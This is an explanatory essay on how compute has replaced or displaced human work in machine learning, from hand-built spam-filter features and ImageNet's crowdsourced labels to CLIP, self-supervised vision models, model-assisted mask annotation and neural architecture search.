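# Compute in place of human labour in machine learning: from feature engineers to labellers to demonstrators

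## The kinds of human work in machine learning and how compute can replace them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives a rule, called a model, from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. Training is the calculation that produces the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in hours of chip use.

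People working on machine learning decide what the computer should measure, label examples with the right answers, design neural networks and write answers for models to copy. Researchers have repeatedly found that they could eliminate one of these jobs by using more compute, but doing so has tended to create another. People disagree about whether this reduces human work or only changes it, partly because they count different things.

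### What people supply to a spam filter

A spam filter classifies each email as spam or not spam. Many early commercial filters used rules that users wrote themselves. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues criticised this approach because it assumed that users could write robust rules and would keep retuning them as junk mail changed.

Their own filter learned from 1,789 real messages already sorted into 1,578 junk and 211 legitimate. This sorting gave each message a label, the correct answer attached to a training example. The filter represented each message by its features, which are measured properties of the raw data. Most of them simply recorded whether a given word occurred. In training, the filter counted how often each feature appeared in junk and in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it combined those frequencies into a probability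 that the message was junk, treating the features as independent of one another.

The team then devised and added about 35 phrase features, such as "FREE!", and about 20 others, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu or whether the message arrived at night. With words alone, 97.1% of the messages that the filter called junk were junk, and it caught 94.3% of all junk. The phrases hardly helped, but adding the 20 other features raised these figures to 100% and 98.3%. Most of those 20 came out of one short meeting, so a little human knowledge helped a lot here, although the test covered only 251 messages and a percentage point is at most two or three messages.

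A more elaborate filter might use a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. A designer usually sets the arrangement of layers and connections, called the architecture, before training starts.

Suppose the mail company also wants the filter to write the user a line explaining why it held a message back. A label is no use for this, because many explanations are acceptable. The company can ask its staff to write several hundred good ones for the model to imitate. Each is a demonstration, a record of a person doing the task. Staff can instead read two of the model's explanations and say which is better. This judgment is called a preference rating, and another model can also give one.

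The company can also score what the model does. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes an attempt and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward might be plus 1 for each spam message stopped and minus 10 for each genuine message lost. The grader, which computes the score, can be a program, another model, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria (such as "mentions the suspicious link") for cases where no automatic test exists. The model works in a practice mailbox, which together with its tasks and graders is called an RL environment. Once the environment is running, nobody has to supply answers one at a time, but an engineer has to build it first, and somebody has to decide that losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

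Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger stage, the model learns from a huge body of text that nobody labelled for the purpose. Post-training covers the later steps, which use demonstrations, ratings or rewards to shape the pretrained model.

### How knowledge trades against data and compute

Paul Graham, a programmer, tried filtering spam with rules he wrote himself and then with word statistics, and described the results in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He spent about six months writing software to recognise particular signs of spam. This was easy at first, since the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam while wrongly flagging 1.2% of good mail. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. He then had a program count every word in about 4,000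 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. The resulting filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail. It also picked up signs he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

These are one man's results on his own mail, and the perfect record did not last. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) reports that Graham's filter wrongly flagged five of about 7,740 good messages. Graham was also still making design decisions, such as counting "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body. This and similar distinctions increased the filter's vocabulary from about 23,000 items to about 187,000. He noted the drawback that spreading the same mail over more items has the same effect as having less mail.

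That remark points to the mechanism. A learner searches among a set of possible rules, its hypothesis space, and a person's knowledge makes the set smaller. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012), gives the standard argument for why this saves data. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of messages. The chance that one bad rule agrees with all of n random examples is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there are |H| rules in the set, the chance that any bad one survives is less than |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. To push that chance below δ it is enough to have

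n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

A simple rule might flag a message if it contains any sign on a list. If an expert has narrowed the candidates to 20 signs, there are 2²⁰ possible lists, and with ε and δ set to 1% the formula gives a requirement of about 1,850 examples. With 10,000 candidate words and no expert, the requirement is about 694,000. Domingos warns that such bounds are extremely loose and that far fewer examples are enough in practice, so only the direction of the difference matters. An expert's choice of signs reduces the number of examples needed, so more examples can replace the expert.

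But the expert may leave out a sign that matters. If "ff0000" is not among the 20, the learner cannot add it, however many examples it sees. Knowledge built in by hand helps most when examples are scarce and can limit the learner when they are plentiful. Some built-in knowledge is always necessary, though. A million examples of a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables leave nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases unseen, and Domingos points out that a learner can only guess at those without some assumption about how cases resemble each other. In his view, a designer can build a given piece of knowledge into the learner or let the learner get it from data, and the scarcest resource of all is "human cycles".

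This does not simply trade labour for compute, because more examples need more labels, and people supply them. Graham's answer was a second delete button, "delete as spam", so that users would label their mail as they deleted it. Pretraining reduces the need for labels further, because most of the learning happens on unlabelled text. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that Spam-T5, a pretrained language model adapted to spam, outperformed the older methods and also did well with only a few labelled emails. Skipping the adaptation worked less well, at least with the chatbots of the time. *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT for Spam Email Detection* (2024) gave ChatGPT a few examples in its instructions and found it worse than neural networks trained on labelled mail, though useful for a small Chinese data set. Someone still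 has to choose the examples. In the tests of *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) on spam text messages, short examples helped most models, and examples of advertising generally worked better than examples of fraud.

The mix of expert time and compute a company chooses depends on their prices. For example, two recipes might produce equally good filters. The design-heavy recipe takes 100 hours of an expert's time and 10 units of compute, while the compute-heavy recipe takes 10 hours and 1,000 units. The expert's rate stays at $50 an hour while the price of compute changes.

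| Price of a unit of compute | Design-heavy recipe | Compute-heavy recipe | Human share of the cheaper recipe's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,100 | $10,500 | 98% |
| $1 | $5,010 | $1,500 | 33% |
| $0.10 | $5,001 | $600 | 83% |

The switch comes when the price of compute falls below about $4.55 a unit. The compute-heavy recipe was already available but too expensive, so the switch requires no new discovery.

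Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to their relative prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using ten times as much compute per hour of labour, the elasticity is 1. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Compute and labour can be substitutes over one range of prices and complements over the next. Between the table's top two rows, compute per hour of labour rises a thousandfold, which is a very strong response. Between the lower two it doesn't change, because no recipe uses fewer than 10 hours of labour, so the human share of the cost rises again.

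### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, turned this exchange into a general claim about the history of the field in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over 70 years, he wrote, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. He had four examples:

- In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.
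- In Go the same thing happened about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract from the 1970s on, and deep learning later went further the same way.
- In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers work as though the compute they have were fixed, and if it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. The built-in knowledge helps at first, then holds the system back because it complicates the method and makes it harder to scale. He thinks researchers should build in only general methods for finding things out, chiefly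 search and learning. The essay is short and selective, and it does not count the fields where hand-built knowledge remained competitive.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered with *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main objection was that the human work had moved. Image-labelling networks owe much of their success to a front end that people designed to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the frame. (Sutton's essay grants that vision networks keep this feature.) For most problems a person still had to design the particular network and its training regime. Brooks also cited a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour from the pixels. Enormous training sets could fix that, but people would have to assemble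 them and put the knowledge into the labels. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" and considered it just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming the colour correction directly.

Brooks's other objections concern cost. Training had become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments. Chips specialised to save power need human designers and tie the hardware to one kind of network. Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, was also slowing, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Sutton's explanation depends on compute getting cheaper. If that stopped, compute would replace human work only as far down the table above as the price already allowed. But the slowdown doesn't quite refute Sutton, because his premise is about the price of a calculation, while Brooks's figure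 is about the capacity of one chip, and a laboratory with money can buy more chips. Brooks thinks everyone should judge a method by its total cost, including the human ingenuity it needs.

Both men have since conceded some points. In a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks grants that speech recognition and image labelling improved radically once researchers dropped explicit models of phonemes, edges and shading. He maintains that engineers still shape the input. Speech systems, for example, typically cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. He adds that thousands of people now prepare data sets. Sutton, interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel after winning the 2024 Turing Award, said that large language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".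 That is close to what Brooks had said about labels, but Sutton draws the opposite conclusion. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

### Three claims about human work

Much of this disagreement persists because "compute replaces human work" can mean at least three things, and the invented filters show that it can be true in one sense without being true in another.

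- Less human work per unit of performance. The hours behind one filter of a given quality fall from 100 to 10. Sutton's examples are about this if they are about labour at all, though he counts no hours. Brooks's complaint about labels is a denial of it: he thinks the hours reappear in the data set.
- A smaller human share of the cost. The share drops from 98% to 33% when the company switches recipes. It then rises to 83% when compute gets cheaper still, although the expert works exactly as long as before.
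- Less human work in total. If one firm would pay $5,100 for a filter and twenty will pay $1,500, experts go from 100 hours of work to 200.

The thousands of people Brooks sees preparing data are evidence against a fall in total human work. They are little evidence about work per unit of performance, because the systems that use their data do far more than the old ones did. Similarly, a program that beats a hand-built rival is no evidence of how many people the field employs.

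Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* accepts that scaling works and concludes that capital and labour "remain complements", because people now steer large learning systems instead of writing the intelligence in by hand. That may well be right, but the article doesn't estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and people could still have work to do whether it is high or low. A reader objected in the comments that the leading laboratories are trying to automate the steering too.

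Hours and costs can also diverge because some human work is unpaid. If a million people each spend one second on Graham's delete-as-spam button, they work about 278 hours in total, and the filter's owner pays them nothing.

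## Image recognition: from designed features to paid labels to unlabelled pictures

Sutton and Brooks both used image recognition as an example, and researchers in that field recorded much of the human work along with the results. A program receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Word counts work as features for email because a single word is often informative, but a single pixel is not. Moving a cat slightly to the left or dimming the light also changes nearly every number in the grid. Until about 2012, most researchers dealt with this by designing calculations that turned the pixels into more stable measurements before any learning began.

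### A recognition system of about 2010

A typical system worked in four steps.

1. The program took thousands of small overlapping patches from the photograph and computed a descriptor, a short list of numbers, for each. The most popular descriptor was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), designed by the computer scientist David Lowe. It measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and adds up the changes in each cell by direction, using eight directions, which makes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Finally it rescales the list so that a change in contrast makes little difference. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) does a similar count on a regular grid over a whole window, and researchers used it mainly to find people and other objects with a characteristic outline.
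2. The program then had to summarise all these patches in a list of fixed length. In the simpler method, a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptors from many training photographs into perhaps 1,000 clusters, known as visual words. The program counted how many patches of a new photograph fell into each cluster, much as a spam filter counts words. A Fisher vector keeps more information. For each cluster it records how far the photograph's patches lie from the centre on average and how spread out they are. With 256 clusters and descriptors compressed to 64 numbers, that gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per photograph.
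3. Counting discards the positions of the patches, so many systems repeated the second step for parts of the picture, such as its quarters, and joined the results.
4. A linear classifier gave the photograph a score for each category by multiplying every number by a learned weight and adding up. The usual choice was a support vector machine (SVM), whose training looks for the weights that separate a category's examples from the rest by the widest margin.

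Only the clusters, the compression and the weights came from data. People had decided what to measure (changes in brightness), how many directions to distinguish (eight), how large a patch should be and how to combine the patches. The best systems combined several such designs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a leading 2010 entry from the company NEC that used SIFT and a second descriptor, put the results through two coding schemes and trained an SVM on the output.

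### How ImageNet got its labels

These systems learned from small collections. Caltech 101, an early standard data set, had 101 categories and commonly 15 to 30 training pictures for each. Li Fei-Fei's group at Princeton thought the field should spend less effort on modelling and more on data, and set out to illustrate most of the nouns in English. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how they took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into about 80,000 concepts. For each concept, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translation, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures on average. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check every picture.

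The group first considered using undergraduates to check the pictures. In a talk eight years later, *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) gave the calculation that ended this plan. Three people would have to check each of 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories. At two pictures a second, this would take 600 million seconds, which is 19 years without a break, or about 83 years of 2,000 working hours. The group then considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but rejected this because a machine-generated data set "can only match the best algorithms of the time". They finally used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

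Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. Workers made mistakes, and they disagreed more about some categories than others, so the number of votes per picture varied. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample from each category, and the group used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to show the object, given each combination of votes for and against. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third vote in favour raised the chance for a Burmese cat to 90%. The system then collected votes on each remaining picture until the probability passed a threshold. A separate group of people checked a sample of the accepted pictures and found that 99.7% were correct.

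By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. If workers accepted one candidate picture in ten, they had looked at about 140 million.

### The 2012 contest

From 2010 the group ran an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training pictures. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, because a photograph might show several things but had only one label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which no guess matched the label.

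Entries using designed features won the first two contests, with errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The best such entry in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds that year, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show little sign of progress.

A neural network now known as AlexNet won in 2012 with an error of 16.4%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by its designers Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports 15.3%, the figure people usually quote. But Russakovsky and colleagues note that the 15.3% entry also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. With the same training data as its rivals, AlexNet was still nearly ten points ahead.

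AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its early layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody has to decide in advance that edges matter or how many directions to count. Krizhevsky and colleagues resized and cropped each picture, subtracted the average from its red, green and blue values, and gave the network the result with no other processing. The network had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards that sold for about $500 each when new.

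The team also used computation to get more training examples from each labelled picture. A program made up to 2,048 shifted and mirrored crops of each picture, and every crop kept the original label. The crops were nearly alike, so they helped far less than 2,048 new pictures would have. Without them, though, the network memorised its training set, and the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

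The labels probably cost far more than the computing. Training used two cards for five to six days, or 240 to 290 card-hours. Nobody labelled the contest's 1.28 million training pictures as a separate job, but the ImageNet group's planning figures allow a rough estimate. Ten candidates per accepted picture, three votes per candidate and two votes a second come to about 5,300 hours of work, and real workers were probably slower. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, this is about $27,000, compared with $1,000 for the cards. The Toronto team paid nothing for the labels, which were free to anyone who entered the contest.

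The network also still depended on human design. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolution builds in "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images, a point Brooks later made. The team also invented a way of normalising the signals between layers, which cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. These contributions were small compared with the ten-point lead, and the team expected further gains simply from faster graphics cards and bigger data sets.

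Other teams switched to convolutional networks almost at once. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. Designed features lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program has to draw a box around each object. The 2013 detection winner still used designed colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore the results. In classification, a trained person gets about 5% wrong. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task.

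### More work for labellers

Researchers soon found that features learned on ImageNet also worked on other tasks. This made AlexNet more important, because new problems did not each need a million labels of their own. Someone who wanted to sort pictures of furniture could take a network trained on ImageNet, keep its features and train only the last step on a modest number of furniture pictures. So the feature engineer's work disappeared from many problems at once, including ones where nobody could have afforded a dataset like ImageNet.

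Demand for labels still grew, partly because people now wanted labels that took longer to make. Drawing a box around an object takes much longer than saying whether a picture contains one. For the contest's detection task, the organisers therefore divided the job among three workers. The first drew a box, the second checked it, and the third checked whether any object still lacked one. The organisers also needed to know which of 200 categories appeared in each of about 400,000 pictures, which would have required about 80 million yes-or-no questions. They reduced the number by asking general questions first, since a picture without any animal needs no questions about dogs, cats or horses. For COCO, a 2014 data set, people went further and traced the outlines of 2.5 million objects.

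Nobody seems to have counted the hours that went into SIFT and its successors, so it is hard to say whether a recognition system of a given quality now took fewer human hours. Total paid work very probably rose, and it shifted from a few hundred specialists to tens of thousands of people who needed almost no training.

### Captions in place of labels

Another drawback of ImageNet's labels is that they cover a fixed list. A network trained on 1,000 categories can't recognise a new one until somebody labels examples of it. But the web is full of pictures that already have text beside them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used this text to train a model called CLIP. They drew up a list of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and phrases from Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 pictures with matching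 text for each term, which gave them 400 million pairs.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step uses N = 32,768 pairs. The program computes a similarity s(i, j) between every picture i and every text j, including all the wrong combinations. The penalty for picture i is

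−ln ( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ),

where the sum runs over all N texts. The penalty is small when the picture's own text scores far above the other 32,767. The program does the same for each text against all the pictures, averages the two and adjusts both networks to reduce the result. In effect every batch is a small labelled data set with 32,768 categories and one example of each, and nobody had to draw up the categories.

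The researchers first trained the model to write out each picture's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a model that only predicted which words the caption contained. Training the model to match pictures with texts instead was another four times more efficient. Together, these changes, devised by a few people, helped about as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have.

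To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "A photo of a dog", one for each category, and picks the closest. On ImageNet its first guess was right 76.2% of the time. The original ResNet-50, a convolutional network, does about as well after training on all 1.28 million ImageNet labels, none of which CLIP used. Training CLIP without those labels took a great deal of compute. The largest version based on a Vision Transformer, a newer network design, took 12 days on 256 professional graphics chips, or about 3,100 chip-days. AlexNet had taken 10 to 12 chip-days on far weaker chips.

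This would not be worthwhile for ImageNet alone, but CLIP can sort pictures into a new set of categories given only their names. Radford and colleagues compared it on 27 data sets with classifiers that used ResNet-50's features and were trained on each data set's own labels. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of them. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on CLIP's own features and estimated how many labelled examples per category these needed to match the accuracy CLIP reached from category names alone. The median over the data sets was 5.4, with a range from less than one to 184. For ImageNet it was 16, or 16,000 pictures in all. Most of the saving in labels therefore came from the features, since anyone who had them could have reached the same accuracy with about 1% of ImageNet's labels.

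Training a classifier on CLIP's features with the full set of ImageNet labels still raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. But average accuracy fell slightly on seven other collections of pictures of similar objects, including drawings and video frames. One possible explanation is that much of the gain came from quirks of the ImageNet collection and would be of little use elsewhere. Radford and colleagues considered this explanation but said they had no confident answer.

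For training, CLIP replaced paid labels with captions that people had written for their own purposes. If an average caption took ten seconds to write, the 400 million captions represent about 1.1 million hours of work, far more than ImageNet's labellers put in. The project also created a small new job, wording the category names. OpenAI's team wrote templates such as "a photo of a {label}, a type of pet" so that the model would not mistake a boxer dog for an athlete, and averaged over many of them. This raised accuracy by almost five points on average over 36 data sets, about as much as using four times the compute. CLIP trained without the usual labels, but its designers repeatedly checked their progress on labelled validation sets, often with thousands of examples each.

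The method does badly on kinds of pictures that rarely appear with captions on the web. CLIP was weak at classifying satellite photographs and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. It classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, less than a very simple classifier using raw pixels, because almost nothing in its training data looked like them. The team estimated that CLIP without labels would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best systems of the day.

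### Pictures without any text

Self-supervised learning does without captions as well. It trains the model on a task whose answer is already in the picture. Earlier researchers had models work out where a patch belonged, restore colour to a grey photograph or fill in a missing piece. Meta's DINO models use two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same picture. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The designers added rules to prevent both networks from giving the same output for every picture, so the outputs can match only if they depend on something the two crops share. If one crop contains a dog's head and the other the whole dog, that tends to be the dog.

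DINOv2, released in 2023, trained on 142 million pictures. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) credits it as the first self-supervised model to match or beat the open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. DINOv3 itself has 7 billion weights and trained on 1.7 billion pictures, according to *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), a robotics paper that uses it. It is about level with CLIP's successors at naming what a whole picture shows, and some of those trained on more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and texts. It is better at tasks that depend on exact location. It scored 66.1 out of 100 on finding and boxing the objects in COCO, and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of assigning every pixel to a category. Both results beat specialised systems, although the team had frozen the 7-billion-weight network and trained only a smaller part on top of it. The label-free training reduced the need for labels,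 but the smaller part still had to learn from boxes and outlines made by people.

DINOv3 required a new training method and selected pictures as well as more compute. In models with more than about 300 million weights, the features for individual parts of a picture got worse as training went on. Siméoni and colleagues developed a remedy called Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between the parts of a picture close to what it was earlier in training. They also had to choose the pictures, since it isn't obvious which of the billions on the web are useful. A program did most of the selecting, and the team then mixed in the pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The choices of the Mechanical Turk workers therefore still affect a model trained without their labels. It is unclear how much this selection matters, because another group got good results in 2025 by enlarging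 its models without any curation.

Self-supervision has a particular advantage for pictures that nobody captions. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same method on satellite images, where CLIP had been weak, and it beat all earlier approaches.

### When the model drafts and people correct

Some labels are too slow to make by hand and do not exist on the web, such as masks, which mark exactly which pixels belong to an object. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes how a team at Meta collected 1.1 billion masks for a model, SAM, by having it help label its own training data. In the first stage, annotators working in a web browser corrected outlines the model suggested, and the team retrained the model as corrected masks came in. In the second, the model filled in the masks it was confident about and people added the ones it had missed. In the third, the model made the masks without people drawing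 any. The first row's figure is the running total minus the number of masks from the second stage, both taken from *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024), a review of these models.

| Stage | Who made the masks | Seconds of human time per hand-made mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | People, starting from the model's suggestions | 34, falling to 14 | 4.3 million |
| Semi-automatic | The model made the easy ones, people the rest | 34 | 5.9 million |
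| Automatic | The model | 0 | 1.1 billion |

The time per mask rose back to 34 seconds in the second stage because the model masked the easy objects and people were left with the harder ones. The average time per item can therefore rise while the total work per picture falls. On these figures, the first two stages took roughly 70,000 to 100,000 hours of human work. Drawing 1.1 billion masks at 14 seconds each would have taken about 4.3 million hours.

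This looks like the approach that the ImageNet group had rejected, and their objection still partly applies. A model that labels its own training data could repeat its mistakes. The first two stages avoided this because people corrected the model where it failed. In the third stage, the program kept only masks the model was confident about and discarded duplicates, so the data could be better than the model's average output. But the automatic masks will still leave out any object that the model consistently misses.

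*SAM 2* (2024) extended the loop to video, where the unit is a masklet, a mask that follows one object from frame to frame. People marked the automatic masklets as satisfactory or not, and annotators repaired a sample of the failures. *SAM 3* (2025) automated much of the checking. This model has to find everything in a picture that fits a short phrase, such as "striped cat", so someone must check that each mask is right and that no striped cat has been left out. People made these judgments first. The team then trained AI checkers on them, so that people could concentrate on the cases where the model was failing. Using the checkers to vet SAM 3's own answers closed about half of the gap between the model and human performance. The team could also produce training data for a new subject area with no human annotation.

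Help from a model can slow annotators down. In a test on video, annotators who started from the model's proposals took 40% longer on each phrase than those who started from scratch (3,221 seconds against 2,307). They found 9% more masklets, but the time per masklet still rose by about a quarter. The proposals helped them find objects they would have overlooked, but checking and repairing the proposals took longer than drawing.

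### Specialist labels and test sets

Labelling medical pictures is harder to automate, because few people are qualified to do it and web captions seldom help. *SurgSLOT* (2025) applied the same kind of loop to videos of operations. One annotator outlined 200 surgical instruments by hand, at 3 masks a minute, and again with the model's help, at 26. A senior consultant surgeon then reviewed the results, and the speed-up does not cover that time. Because the annotator's time per mask fell almost ninefold, the surgeon's review became a larger share of the remaining work. Self-supervised features can also reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses DINOv3 to outline structures in medical images from only a few labelled examples, though a specialist has to provide those.

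Test sets are also difficult to automate because if a model drafts the answers it will later be tested on, its own mistakes may count as correct. The SAM 2 team therefore used its first batch of masks, which people had made frame by frame, as the standard for judging the faster methods that came later. Test labels also need more careful checking as systems improve. When Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. That hardly mattered when the best program failed on 28% of the pictures. By 2017, the winning error was 2.25%, and wrong labels at a rate of 0.3% could have accounted for about a seventh of the remaining mistakes.

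## Model design: architecture search and how much structure to build in

AlexNet learned its own features, but its designers still had to choose how many layers to use, how to connect them and how large to make the filters. After 2012 some experts came to specialise in such choices, which they made largely by trial and error. Researchers tried to replace this work with compute in two ways. Some had a program search for the architecture. Others built fewer assumptions about images into the network and let it learn the rest from more data.

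### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) observed that the field had moved from designing features to designing architectures, and set out to automate architecture design. In their system, a small network called the controller specifies a convolutional network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into that layer. A program then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The controller's reward is the cube of the network's accuracy on another 5,000 pictures.

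The controller assigns a probability to every option, and the rewards shift these probabilities. After a batch of m networks, the program changes the controller's weights in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) × (Rₖ − b),

where aₜ is the t-th choice made for network k, Rₖ is that network's reward and b is a running average of earlier rewards. If a network beats the recent average, all the choices behind it become more likely next time, and if it falls short they become less likely. A single reward doesn't reveal which choice deserved the credit, so the controller needs a great many trained networks to learn from. Zoph and Le trained 12,800, with 800 running at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs).

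The best network found by the search had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network, had 3.74%, and a newer version of it had 3.46%. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so the search's network misclassified nine fewer than the original DenseNet and 19 more than the newer version.

The search also relied on a good deal of human help. The network that the controller proposed had about 7 million weights and an error of 4.47%, compared with 4.10% for a DenseNet of the same size. Zoph and Le reduced the error to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer themselves, which raised the number of weights to 37 million. They had also decided where to put the two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and they tuned the finished network's training settings in a separate small search.

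*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the 800 GPUs ran for two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that is about $270,000. Nobody seems to have recorded how long DenseNet took to design, but the same money would have paid for 2,700 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. So in 2016 compute could replace the expert who designed the architecture, but it probably didn't save money.

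### Sharing weights between candidates

Nearly all of that compute went into training networks from scratch, each of which was measured once and then discarded. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains every candidate. For each batch of pictures, the program picks a candidate at random and updates only the weights that candidate uses, which also updates any other candidate that shares them. Once the shared weights are trained, the program can score thousands of candidates without training each one separately.

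ENAS (2018) combined this idea with a controller like Zoph and Le's. DARTS, published soon afterwards, uses no controller. At each position in the network, it runs all the possible operations and blends their outputs. Training adjusts the proportions along with the network's weights, and at the end the program keeps the operations with the largest shares.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimate that evaluating one CIFAR-10 candidate takes about 4 GPU-hours with full training and about 0.8 minutes with shared weights. A DARTS search took 5 GPU-days, against 2,000 for NASNet, a successor to the 2016 system. At a dollar per GPU-hour, the DARTS search cost $120, or little more than an hour of the expert's time. Most of the reduction in GPU time came from a better method, so in this case human ingenuity replaced compute.

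The published figures leave out some of the computation. Shared weights give only a rough estimate of a candidate's quality, and the outcome depends on the random starting point, so researchers have to run the search several times and then train the winners properly. Even ordinary training can give a misleading ranking if it stops early. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, the design that was best of four after 100 passes over the data was the worst after 600.

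### Random search as a baseline

Zoph and Le had compared their controller with random choice on a language task, and the controller was clearly better. Later comparisons were less careful. The ENAS paper trained a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper tried 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same compute as its rivals and tested two efficient versions of it. The first gives every random candidate one pass of training, then gives the best quarter four times as much, and so on, which let them try over 700 candidates in 9 GPU-days. The second also picks candidates at random but scores them with shared weights.

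| Method | Search cost, GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, rerun by DARTS's designers | 6 | 2.91% (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 5 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search, stopping poor candidates early | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

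Random search with shared weights came within a tenth of a percentage point of DARTS's error, although five further runs gave errors between 2.86% and 3.00%. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting the next word in English text, random search slightly beat DARTS in one run and did worse in another, and a recurrent network designed by hand beat both methods.

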